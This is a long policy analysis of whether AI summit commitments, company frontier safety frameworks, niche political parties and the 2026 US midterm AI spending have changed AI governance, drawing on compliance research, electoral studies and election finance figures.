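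Companies that sign a promise may be the ones that already planned to do what they promised. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a policy, but two Chinese companies are too few and too different from the rest to show whether signing led the others to publish. The summit most likely led several companies to publish sooner, and may have led a few to publish that otherwise would not have.

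The hosts in Paris did little to enforce the deadline. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Campos and Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, the official programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised policies. Participants instead presented their policies in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Supporters of recurring summits expect each meeting to check the promises made at the last one, but at Paris METR, the Midas Project and other outsiders did that work.

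### What the policies commit companies to

A company can publish a policy without changing what it does, and vague wording makes it hard to establish whether the policy has led the company to test, delay or withhold a model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The standard is deliberately demanding, and the researchers accept that a young industry will fall short of it. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the difficulty of the standard only partly explains the low scores.

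The next table groups the twelve companies by when they wrote their policies. The averages are calculated from Stelling and colleagues' scores. The other figures come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies as they stood in December 2025.

| | Policy before Seoul | Policy after Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3 | 9 |
| Average score | 29% | 16% |
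| Policies with conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 6 |
| Policies with conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Policies with both | 3 | 3 |

The promise to stop that companies made in Seoul covered both development and deployment. Among the companies that wrote their policies afterwards, only Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 included conditions for halting both. Cohere included no conditions for halting either. The summit therefore seems to have been more successful at getting companies to publish policies than at getting them to commit to stopping.

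These scores have two weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its policy, and G42 came first among the later nine. The scores are also based on documents, so a careful company that publishes little may score below a careless one that writes well.

The policies are especially weak on thresholds, which were central to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies use words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity, or say only that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause. Few state clearly who makes the final decision. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise worded this way.

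xAI's policy shows how easily a company can move a threshold. Its draft contained specific limits for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on tests of cyberattack skills, and in August it published a final policy without them. It had also promised to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them.

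Anthropic's conduct in 2026 looks more like what the Seoul promise requires. Its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software without human guidance, and some attempts cost under $50. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic did not release a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public until June. This was a change in behaviour, but Anthropic had a policy for such cases before Seoul and might well have done the same without the summit. Restraint by a company that wrote its policy after Seoul would be better evidence that the promise changes behaviour.

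### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them also made their restraint depend on what competitors did.

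Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI and that several of the seven experts who graded the companies share its concerns. Those views may have lowered the grades, which ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls. That may be a fair complaint about its grade, but it does not explain why Mistral still had no published policy more than a year after the deadline.

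The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, but a company can still claim to comply by deciding that a risk it once called intolerable is tolerable. The removal of Anthropic's pledge shows that a public promise to two governments was not enough to keep the pledge in place. It does not show that the summit achieved nothing, because the pledge was older than the summit.

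### Easy promises and hard ones

Companies kept the promise to publish much better than the promise to stop. Political scientists have seen this pattern in treaties. By the 1990s, many of them had noticed that states keep most of their agreements even though violations are rarely punished, and some concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) disagreed, arguing in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may comply because most agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway.

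An agreement's depth is how much it requires states to change from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each side more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment to hold. A high rate of compliance without enforcement may therefore mean only that the agreement was shallow.

A promise that some companies break can do more good than one they all keep. Suppose ten companies each test new models for three weeks. If they promise to test for at least three weeks, all ten comply and nothing changes. If they promise seven weeks and only five comply while the rest stay at three, compliance is 50 percent, but the average test lengthens from three weeks to five.

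A promise can also become deeper while its wording stays the same. A pledge to halt at a dangerous threshold required little of companies in 2024, when they expected their models to stay below it for some time. By 2026 the leading models were much closer to it, and keeping the same pledge might have meant losing months of sales to a competitor. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, companies are likely to abandon an unenforced promise at this point.

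This argument becomes circular if every kept promise counts as shallow and every broken one as deep, because no evidence could then prove it wrong. Researchers have to estimate a promise's depth separately, by finding out what the signers were planning before they signed. The date of each company's first policy gives a rough estimate for the Seoul promise to publish. The best evidence on the promise to halt would be internal plans, which companies do not release.

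### When a promise becomes law

Several governments have since turned parts of the voluntary commitments into legal requirements. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a policy on catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a risk policy that meets certain criteria. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have given European regulators a policy that the public has not seen.

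Laws also cover some matters that companies' own rules did not. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had no written rule requiring it to report serious incidents to any outside body. California now requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

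The summits may have helped by giving legislators a familiar kind of document to require. Velasco and colleagues say the European code built on commitments from the earlier summits. This is plausible, but legislators could also have borrowed the idea from the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less. Minimum standards would reduce this problem, because companies could not avoid them by removing promises from their policies.

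The US government's most forceful intervention of 2026 used export-control rules and did not rely on a summit promise either. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. It later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. These orders changed what the companies did, at least for a time, whether or not they made anyone safer.

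### Safety institutes and early access to models

Governments made promises of their own at Bletchley and Seoul, with mixed results.

| Promise | What followed | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Support further editions of the International AI Safety Report | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Output |
| Create or expand AI safety institutes and connect them | New institutes in several countries, and a network that first met in November 2024 | Output |
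| Propose shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | No shared thresholds by the deadline | None |
| Test advanced models before release, with the companies' agreement | Little access at first, then joint British and American tests in late 2024 | Behaviour |

The missing thresholds were the hardest item. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, said they would aim to work out when a model's abilities become a severe risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. An agreed threshold could have obliged governments to act when a model crossed it, whereas supporting another report commits them to very little.

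Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with the creation of the national institutes, but some were already under way. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months before Bletchley, and Canada announced funding for its own in April 2024, a month before Seoul. South Korea and France are better evidence of the summits' influence. South Korea opened its institute six months after hosting the second summit, and France created one ten days before hosting the third. Both governments may still have been motivated more by wanting to look like good hosts than by the promise.

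The institutes' priorities soon changed. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the task of resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. That December, the members of the international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Both national institutes continued to test models for abilities that could help attackers, so their technical work changed less than their new names suggest. But a body that must defend American companies against foreign rules is less likely to help write common limits.

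Developers were slow to provide the access they had promised. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but five months later, in April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company. Government testers now had access that few outsiders had been given before. The summits probably contributed, since they produced the promise and helped create the institutes that could do the testing.

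Giving a government body access may also have reduced one particular risk. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. But the institute was working under its own agreement with OpenAI, and could not have stopped a release if the company had refused to fix the flaws.

The International AI Safety Report has had less visible influence. About 100 scientists contributed to the first full edition, but RUSI reports that the organisers in Paris moved discussion of it to a back room. Accepting the same account of the danger might make it easier for governments to agree on a limit, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players cooperated only when they knew almost exactly where the danger began. No report on AI can yet provide that precision. Producing the report was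 a success, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular decision.

### Australia's missing institute

Australia endorsed the Seoul Declaration along with nine other countries and the European Union, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A year later, it still had no AI safety institute. Before the federal election of May 2025, Australians for AI Safety began a campaign on the issue and said Australia was the only signatory that had not yet created one.

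The group published an open letter from experts, a scorecard of candidates' positions, and tools for writing to the candidates. It asked for the promised institute and an AI act with mandatory safeguards for high-risk systems. Election forecasts gave about a 40 percent chance that no party would win a majority, which would have given independent members more bargaining power. Instead, the governing Labor Party won a large majority.

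In November 2025, eighteen months after Seoul, the Australian government nevertheless announced the institute it had promised abroad. The campaigners had also wanted an act, which Australia had not promised abroad. The national plan that the government published in December relied mainly on existing laws instead.

This fits Putnam's account of summits, in which a foreign promise strengthens people at home who already want the policy. But an institute, with a budget of about 30 million Australian dollars, is much cheaper than an act and far less likely to provoke opposition from companies. The government might have chosen it for those reasons alone. Ministers' papers or testimony could show whether the Seoul promise came up when they made the decision. Without that evidence, the case suggests that campaigners can use an unkept promise, but not that a promise can get an expensive policy adopted.

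### Records from other voluntary promises

The most detailed study of AI companies' promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. It answered them for all 16 companies, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

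The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This does not prove that they left valuable weights unprotected, because companies have a good reason to keep security measures secret and several of the signers hardly develop models.

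The study measures public evidence that companies did what they promised, not whether the promise made them do it. Companies that signed in the first round tended to score higher, but they were also the largest developers, with the most staff and press attention. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they changed because of it. Such reports would help if someone could check them, since every company would like to say it had changed a lot.

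Promises between governments have a better record on paper. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gives a country 1 point for keeping a summit promise, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing, and converts the average to a percentage. G7 members have typically scored around 75 percent, and G20 members slightly less. A country that partly keeps every promise gets 50 percent, so 75 is less impressive than it sounds. The scores also do not show how many of the promised policies governments had already planned, which is the weakness Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified.

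The Nuclear Security Summits are a closer precedent for the AI series. From 2010 to 2016, leaders met four times to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Countries brought specific national promises as well as negotiating a common text. In 2016 the White House said that countries had carried out nearly three-quarters of the more than 260 promises they had made at the first three meetings. The White House was praising summits it had organised, but other parts of the record are easier to verify. At the first meeting, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the second, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before that summit opened.

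Removing the uranium was an outcome as well as a change in behaviour, because it can no longer be stolen from those sites. The summits were only partly responsible. The United States had been running a programme to remove such material since 2004, and it offered Ukraine money and a new research facility in return. The summit most likely added a deadline and the attention of presidents. Ukraine also gave up something it hardly used, whereas a pause would require AI companies to give up their most valuable work. Even these summits depended on relations between great powers, and Russia did not attend the last one.

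Making a promise legally binding may not solve the problem. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance usually worked, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and security mostly did not. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Governments may accept enforcement more readily where they already want to comply, so adding it to a treaty might not make the treaty work. Still, the finding suggests that an AI treaty without enforcement would have much the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

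### An experiment for the Geneva summit

The organisers of the 2027 summit could test whether public promises change what companies do. Suppose twelve companies agree to take part, and the organisers draw up ten specific measures, such as giving outside testers four weeks with each new model. For each company, the organisers choose five measures at random and ask it to promise those in public. A year later, auditors with access to internal records check which of the ten measures each company carried out.

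This would give 60 promised measures and 60 that nobody had promised. Because the choice was random, measures a company already planned to take would be equally likely to fall in either group. If companies carried out 30 percent of the unpromised measures and 55 percent of the promised ones, a trial of this size would detect the difference about four times in five, assuming the results were independent. In practice, each company's decisions would be related to one another, so the trial would be somewhat less sensitive. The auditors would also have to watch for companies that neglected the unpromised measures to pay for the promised ones.

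No organiser could choose at random which companies pause, so the best evidence on whether companies keep the promise to pause would come from one whose model had crossed its own danger threshold while a rival was only weeks behind. Internal records could show whether the company stopped, what it lost by any delay, and whether the people who made the decision thought the promise bound them.

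## Do small parties change the policies of large ones?

Companies have mostly not bound themselves to stop AI development, so governments would probably have to impose any lasting pause. A small party can influence a government in three ways. It can win office and run a ministry or lead the government. It can join a coalition, or support one from outside, in return for particular policies. In 2017, New Zealand's Greens agreed to support a Labour-led government, and Labour promised them a climate law that parliament passed two years later. A small party can also take enough votes from a larger party to make that party change its policy, even if the small party wins no seats.

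Political scientists have studied all three routes, mainly through Green and radical-right parties. They call these niche parties because each campaigns mainly on one or a few issues that larger parties neglect. No AI party has a track record, so these parties are the closest precedents.

### Ignore, oppose or adopt

Meguid (2005), in *Competition Between Unequals*, argues that a new party's success depends heavily on whether large parties ignore its issue, oppose its position or adopt it. Their choice affects how much attention voters pay to the issue and which party voters trust to deal with it (issue ownership).

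| Large party's response | Attention to the issue | Party that voters trust on it | Newcomer's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Oppose | Rises | The newcomer | Rises |
| Adopt | Rises | The large party, if voters believe it | Falls |

Meguid studied the vote for Green and radical-right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. The large parties' tactics explained the new parties' share of the vote better than electoral rules or social conditions did.

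An AI party's share of the vote would be a poor measure of its success, because if a large party adopted its policy, the AI party would lose votes but get what it wanted. Britain's Greens won 15 percent of the vote in the European election of 1989. The larger parties then took up environmental issues, which Meguid calls "stealing the environmental title", and the Greens won 0.5 percent in the general election of 1992.

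Meguid argues that large parties can also use a newcomer to hurt each other. In 2006 the Republican senator Rick Santorum and his supporters helped a Green candidate try to get on the ballot in Pennsylvania, hoping to take votes from his Democratic opponent. A company that opposed AI regulation could similarly fund an AI party to take votes from candidates who support regulation.

Large parties tend to write less about the environment after Green parties gain votes, according to the political scientist Tarik Abou-Chadi, who compared 521 manifestos of large parties in sixteen Western European countries from 1980 to 2011. Their position on the environment stayed the same. When radical-right parties gained votes, however, large parties wrote more about multiculturalism and took a more restrictive position on it.

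His explanation is that voters trust Greens on the environment more than they trust radical-right parties on immigration. In a survey of six countries, 42 percent of people who considered the environment a leading problem thought a Green party would handle it best. Only 16 percent of those worried about immigration said the same of a radical-right party. A large party that talks about the environment therefore risks drawing attention to the Greens.

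Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries had found the opposite, that large parties emphasise the environment more when Greens do well. The two results differ largely because the researchers made different comparisons. If voters in one country care more about nature, its Greens will win more votes and all its parties will write more about the environment, even if neither causes the other. Abou-Chadi compared each party with itself over time, which removes such lasting differences between countries. His result is therefore better evidence of how Green success affects other parties' manifestos, although parties may not do what their manifestos promise.

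The evidence on the radical right is stronger still. In *The Causal Effect of Radical Right Success on Mainstream Parties' Policy Positions* (2018), Abou-Chadi and Krause compared cases where a radical-right party narrowly entered parliament with cases where one narrowly failed to, and concluded that success itself moves large parties towards anti-immigrant positions. In an interview for Populism Observer's *The contagious effect of the radical right* (2019), Abou-Chadi called this shift counterproductive because voters have little reason to choose an imitation over the original.

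That seems to contradict Meguid, who expects a new party to suffer when a large party adopts its position. A party's age may explain part of the difference. Young Green parties lose votes when large parties copy them, while older ones gain, presumably because voters already associate the older parties with the issue. An AI party would be young, so it could still lose votes to a large party that copied it.

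Almost everyone wants AI to be safe, just as almost everyone wants clean air, and large parties can agree with that while saying little. A pause in AI development is more like immigration, because voters disagree about the policy itself. If an AI party grew by demanding a pause, large parties would find it harder to avoid taking a side, but some might oppose it.

### Seats and ministries

The best evidence that small parties change policy, and not only manifestos, comes from local government in Sweden. A small party's own effect is hard to isolate because voters who elect Greens, for example, may also push every other party to be greener. Folke (2009), in *Shades of Brown and Green*, avoided this problem by using close results in almost 300 municipalities. Most of his analysis compared places where a party was within about 0.25 percentage points of the vote from gaining or losing a seat.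 Whether the party got the seat was close to chance, so later differences in policy were probably due to the seat.

The effects on immigration and environmental policy were large, but Folke found no statistically significant effect on tax rates. Moving one percent of a council's seats from the anti-immigration party New Democracy to the pro-immigration Liberals led an average municipality of 30,000 people to admit about ten more refugees a year. Raising the Greens' share of the seats by five percentage points, at the expense of most other parties, could be enough to make a municipality buy green energy or run environmental information campaigns. These figures come from a working paper, but Folke later published the method and the study in a peer-reviewed journal (Folke 2014).

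These effects probably came from the small parties' votes or their role in coalitions, since just having a voice on the council did not explain them. *The Power of Parties* (Fiva, Folke and Sørensen, 2018) also found that small shifts in seats changed policy in Norway, including property taxes and childcare spending. Councils in both countries use proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. The studies therefore provide little evidence about parties that win votes but no seats.

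For national governments, the evidence is weaker. *Party families and greenhouse gas emissions* (Jahn 2021) studied 21 rich democracies from 1990 to 2018. In a cabinet of 20, one more Green minister was associated with a fall of 77.5 kilograms in annual emissions per person after about two and a half years, or about 0.8 percent in a country that emits 10 tonnes per person. Social democratic ministers made no reliable difference.

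Jahn tried delays of one to four years for each country and kept those that best fitted the data, which can make chance look like an effect. For comparison, if an effect does not exist, four independent tests for it have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5 percent standard. The Green result held up in a check for lasting differences between countries, but other checks weakened it.

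The model also controls for changes in coal, oil and gas use, so the estimate leaves out much of any reduction in emissions that Green ministers achieved by getting a country to burn less fuel. The figure of 77.5 kilograms could therefore be too high or too low.

Other studies have mixed results. *Are left-wing party strength and corporatism good for the environment?* found less air pollution where Green and similar left-libertarian parties were stronger in parliament, in data on up to 21 countries until 1999. But after the Greens took over the government of the German state of Baden-Württemberg in 2011, researchers found no evidence that the change of government reduced carbon dioxide emissions or increased the overall use of renewable energy. They estimated that the share of wind power was lower than it would have been without the change.

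A German state controls less of its energy policy than a national government does, which may partly explain the conflict. Emissions also depend on the weather, the economy and decisions made decades ago. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2015) argue in *Greener governments* that the policies a government adopts are a more direct test of a party's influence. Simple correlations between seats and policy were misleading in Folke's data, which is another reason for caution.

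*Do parties matter for international environmental cooperation?* is the study closest to the case of an AI agreement. It examined how 21 countries responded to 64 environmental treaties. Governments with a greener overall position were more likely to ratify, but environment ministers made no difference. If AI is similar, a small party in a coalition should care more about shaping the government's common programme than about running the ministry responsible for AI.

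### How 4 percent can elect the wrong party

Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose Party A favours some limits on AI, Party B opposes them, and A would beat B by 51 percent to 49 in a two-party race. A new AI party then wins 4 percent, taking 3.5 points from A and 0.5 from B. The table also shows what happens if the new party wins 6 percent, and how the same votes would divide 100 seats under a proportional system where parties need at least 5 percent to enter parliament.

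| Votes for A, B and the AI party | Winner under plurality rule | Seats under the proportional system |
|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49%, none | A | A 51, B 49 |
| 47.5%, 48.5%, 4% | B | A 49, B 51, AI party 0 |
| 46%, 48%, 6% | B | A 46, B 48, AI party 6 |

With 4 percent of the vote, the AI party makes the larger party closer to its views lose under either system. With 6 percent, the same happens under plurality rule, but in the proportional parliament neither large party has a majority. The AI party can then give A a majority of 52 in return for an AI law. In a proportional system, a few more votes can therefore take a small party over the threshold and let it bargain for a law instead of helping its opponents win.

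The damage depends on which party the votes come from. If the AI party gets 4 percent of the vote, B wins only if more than three-quarters of the AI party's voters would otherwise have chosen A. If its voters came equally from both parties, A would still win by 49 percent to 47.

A can try to win the votes back by adopting the policy. Suppose that this recovers 3 of the 4 points but drives some of A's other voters to B. Each voter who switches takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so adopting the policy helps A only if it loses less than one point to B. This is a low limit for a policy as disruptive as a pause. A would have more reason to offer a smaller concession, such as more money for safety testing.

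Vote-splitting of this kind probably decided the American presidential election of 2000. Ralph Nader of the Green Party won about 97,000 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush carried by 537 votes, according to PBS. Many of Nader's voters would otherwise have chosen Bush, but Al Gore needed a net gain of less than 1 percent of Nader's votes to win the state. In 2001 Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that Gore had helped to negotiate. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a treaty of that kind, so Gore might not have got it ratified, but the Green candidacy had helped to elect the candidate less likely to try.

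### American Greens and Ross Perot

Kuperman's proposal for an American AI party relies partly on research into Green parties, including the link Jahn found between Greens in government and lower emissions. But that link concerns parties that hold ministries, and no Green has ever served in the US cabinet, so it does not support Kuperman's claim that a party can change policy without winning.

He also cites evidence that Democrats adopt greener platforms when Green candidates run in competitive elections. This evidence is closer to his plan, but he describes it only as an association. Greens may choose to run where voters already care about the environment, and Democrats there would have reason to make greener promises anyway.

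*Life of the Party or Just a Third Wheel?* (Lee, 2008) argues that a small party can have influence before it enters a race. In US House elections from 2000 to 2004, Democratic and Republican candidates, particularly incumbents, advertised on more issues when a third-party challenge was more likely. The threat of a Green candidate was also associated with differences between Democratic and Republican advertising on the environment. However, advertising is easy to change, so it is weak evidence of how the winners will vote in Congress.

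The threat of a third party may also push the large parties apart. In *Anticipating Entry*, Lee found that Democratic and Republican candidates in the 1996 House elections took positions further from each other where a third party was more likely to run. That could make it harder for a treaty to win the votes it needs from both parties in the Senate.

Kuperman's other Green example is the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in clean energy that Jill Stein campaigned on in 2012 and leading Democrats took up in 2018. E&E News' *Reports of the Green Party's death were exaggerated* also traces the Democrats' version to Stein, citing her 2016 campaign. But Stein at most helped to spread an idea. The journalist Thomas Friedman had used the phrase in 2007, and a British group had published a plan under that name in 2008. The Democrats' 2019 resolution was non-binding, and no senator voted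 for it.

Ross Perot is a better precedent. He won 19 percent of the vote in the 1992 presidential election, campaigning against the budget deficit and free trade. In Ronald Rapoport and Walter Stone's account of his influence, which Lee summarises, a candidate attracts a large group of voters with identifiable concerns, a large party takes up those concerns to win them over, and the voters move to that party and change it from within. The Republicans courted Perot's voters in 1994 by promising a balanced budget and term limits, and won the House for the first time in 40 years.

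This supports the idea that a losing candidate can change a large party, but the conditions are hard to meet. Voters in 1992 were unusually dissatisfied with both parties, and Perot won almost four times the 5 percent that Kuperman hopes for. He was much less successful on trade. Republicans took up the part of his programme that suited them, but most of them voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which he opposed and Congress approved in 1993. Kuperman sees echoes of Perot in Trump's protectionism, but it came more than twenty years later, and lost factory jobs and competition from China are at least as likely to explain it.

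### UKIP and the vote to leave

The UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, is the clearest case of a party with almost no seats in the national parliament helping to change a country's international commitments. It won 3 percent of the vote and no seats in the 2010 general election. By late 2012, it was polling at around 10 percent. In January 2013 the Conservative prime minister, David Cameron, promised a referendum on membership if his party won the next election.

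UKIP kept gaining support after the Conservatives promised a referendum. It came first in the 2014 European election with 27 percent of the vote, and won 13 percent in the 2015 general election, though only one seat. The Conservatives won a majority in that election, so they had to hold the referendum. In June 2016, 52 percent voted to leave the EU, and in the 2017 general election UKIP's vote fell below 2 percent.

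Cameron was also under pressure from his own party. In October 2011, 81 Conservative members of parliament had already defied him by voting for a referendum. UKIP made it harder for him to keep refusing them, much as foreign pressure at the Bonn summit strengthened people who already wanted the policy. *When shifting backfires* says that large parties often change their position on European integration when a niche party threatens them, as Cameron did, and finds that centre-right parties can lose votes by doing so.

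Two features of the British system helped UKIP. European elections were proportional, so the party won seats, money and publicity that it could not win at Westminster. The referendum then let people vote to leave the EU without voting for UKIP. An AI party would benefit from both, but voters could also reject a pause in a referendum, which would give governments a reason to drop the subject.

### Leaving is easier than joining

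UKIP wanted Britain to leave the EU, which EU law lets any member do without the others' agreement. A party that wants its country to join a new agreement has to persuade its own government, which then has to persuade other governments.

An agreement that needs every member is easier to end than to create. Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign has a 30 percent chance of changing any one government's policy, independently of the others. If a new agreement requires two governments to change policy, the campaign for it has a 9 percent chance of success. If an existing agreement ends when either of two governments leaves, opponents campaigning in both countries have a 51 percent chance of ending it.

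Climate research supports the same conclusion. Across the EU, researchers found that emissions rose soon after right-wing populists entered government, while the Green party effect that Jahn found took more than two years to appear. The studies used different countries and methods, so the comparison is rough. Meyerrose (2025) also reports some evidence that climate policy provokes a voter backlash, which hurts centre-left parties and helps the far right. A pause on AI could have a similar effect if it raised prices or eliminated jobs.

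A government can join a treaty more easily when the text is already agreed, as it was for the 64 treaties in the ratification study. A greener government only had to decide whether to ratify them. No treaty on pausing AI exists yet, so an AI party would first have to get its government to propose one, and other governments might still refuse.

### Where an AI party would have the best chance

Proportional systems with low thresholds suit an AI party best. The Netherlands gives a seat to any party with about 0.7 percent of the vote, while Sweden requires 4 percent and Germany 5. The party would also need larger parties willing to govern with it. In nine European countries over twenty years, the Greens' power depended on their position on ordinary left-right issues, while changes in their environmental position had no significant effect on policy. A moderate AI party that could work with either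 side would therefore probably achieve more than one that kept making its AI demands stricter.

Proportional representation and coalition government also limit what any one party can do. *How do right-wing populist parties influence climate and renewable energy policies?* found that these parties had weaker effects on climate policy in countries with such systems. Coalition partners can slow a small party whether it wants cooperation or opposes it. But if the party gets an agreement adopted, coalition partners also make it harder for a later new party to undo.

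Under plurality rule, the party would need close elections, voters concentrated in the right places, and a believable offer to withdraw. Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, used such an offer in 2019, when his new Brexit Party stood aside in every seat the Conservatives had won at the previous election. An American AI party could offer to stand aside for any candidate who signed a specific pledge, and run only against those who refused. That would reduce the risk of electing an opponent of AI limits, but the party would need enough discipline to keep its promise, which it might not have. The Libertarians were well placed to gain from discontent with both large parties in 2024, but internal crises paralysed their campaign, according to Tamas.

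An AI party could most easily win power in countries that don't build the most advanced AI. A Dutch or Swedish party could get its government to fund a safety institute or press for talks, and a German one could also influence the European Union's position. The United States, where a change of policy would matter most, has one of the electoral systems least favourable to small parties, and China has no competitive elections.

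## Has electoral pressure on AI reached foreign policy?

People who want limits on AI can seek them without forming their own party, by funding and endorsing candidates in existing parties and lobbying whoever wins. Supporters and opponents of regulation both did this on a large scale in the 2026 US congressional elections, which are therefore the best test so far of whether voters and donors can push a government towards an international agreement.

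### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, co-founded by Brad Carson, wants stronger safeguards. McHugh reports that its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic does not allow the group to spend Anthropic's donations on elections. However, donations that cover a group's other costs leave it more of its other money for campaigns.

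| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by June 2026 | More than $100 million | More than $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The fundraising figures come from two Axios articles, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The rest come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

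A third group, Tomorrow Together, supported only Democrats. It spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to Riccardi. That included $2.5 million on advertisements against Republican senators in Ohio and Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). The Ohio senator, Jon Husted, lost by about five points.

The two networks' figures add up to $117 million, but other sources give lower totals. The writer Molly White's tracker shows $79 million in House and Senate races, and Gage's figures for super PACs add up to $72 million. White's count leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's election, where Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. The networks may also count costs that do not appear in federal records.

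### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of laws like the RAISE Act, which Leading the Future disliked.

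The attack on Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he would not give again. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the time of the primary. Its organisers attributed the donations to anger at the industry's spending, although they had an interest in saying so.

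After the primaries, both networks withdrew from most close races. Sledge found that they had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's allies then made one large exception, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

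### Why winning 41 races may mean little

A group can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and its money makes no difference. On average, 38 of them win. Another group backs ten candidates who each have a 50 percent chance and raises that to 60 percent. It can expect six winners, one more than without its money. The first group has the higher win rate even though only the second group's money affects who sits in Congress.

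Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races, but many ran in safe seats. If their average chance of winning was already 85 percent, that is the result to expect if the money achieved nothing. Public First's candidates won 10 of their 17 races, or 59 percent. If each had started with an even chance, they would have won ten or more about 31 percent of the time by luck alone. Neither record shows that the spending decided many races, though it may have decided a few.

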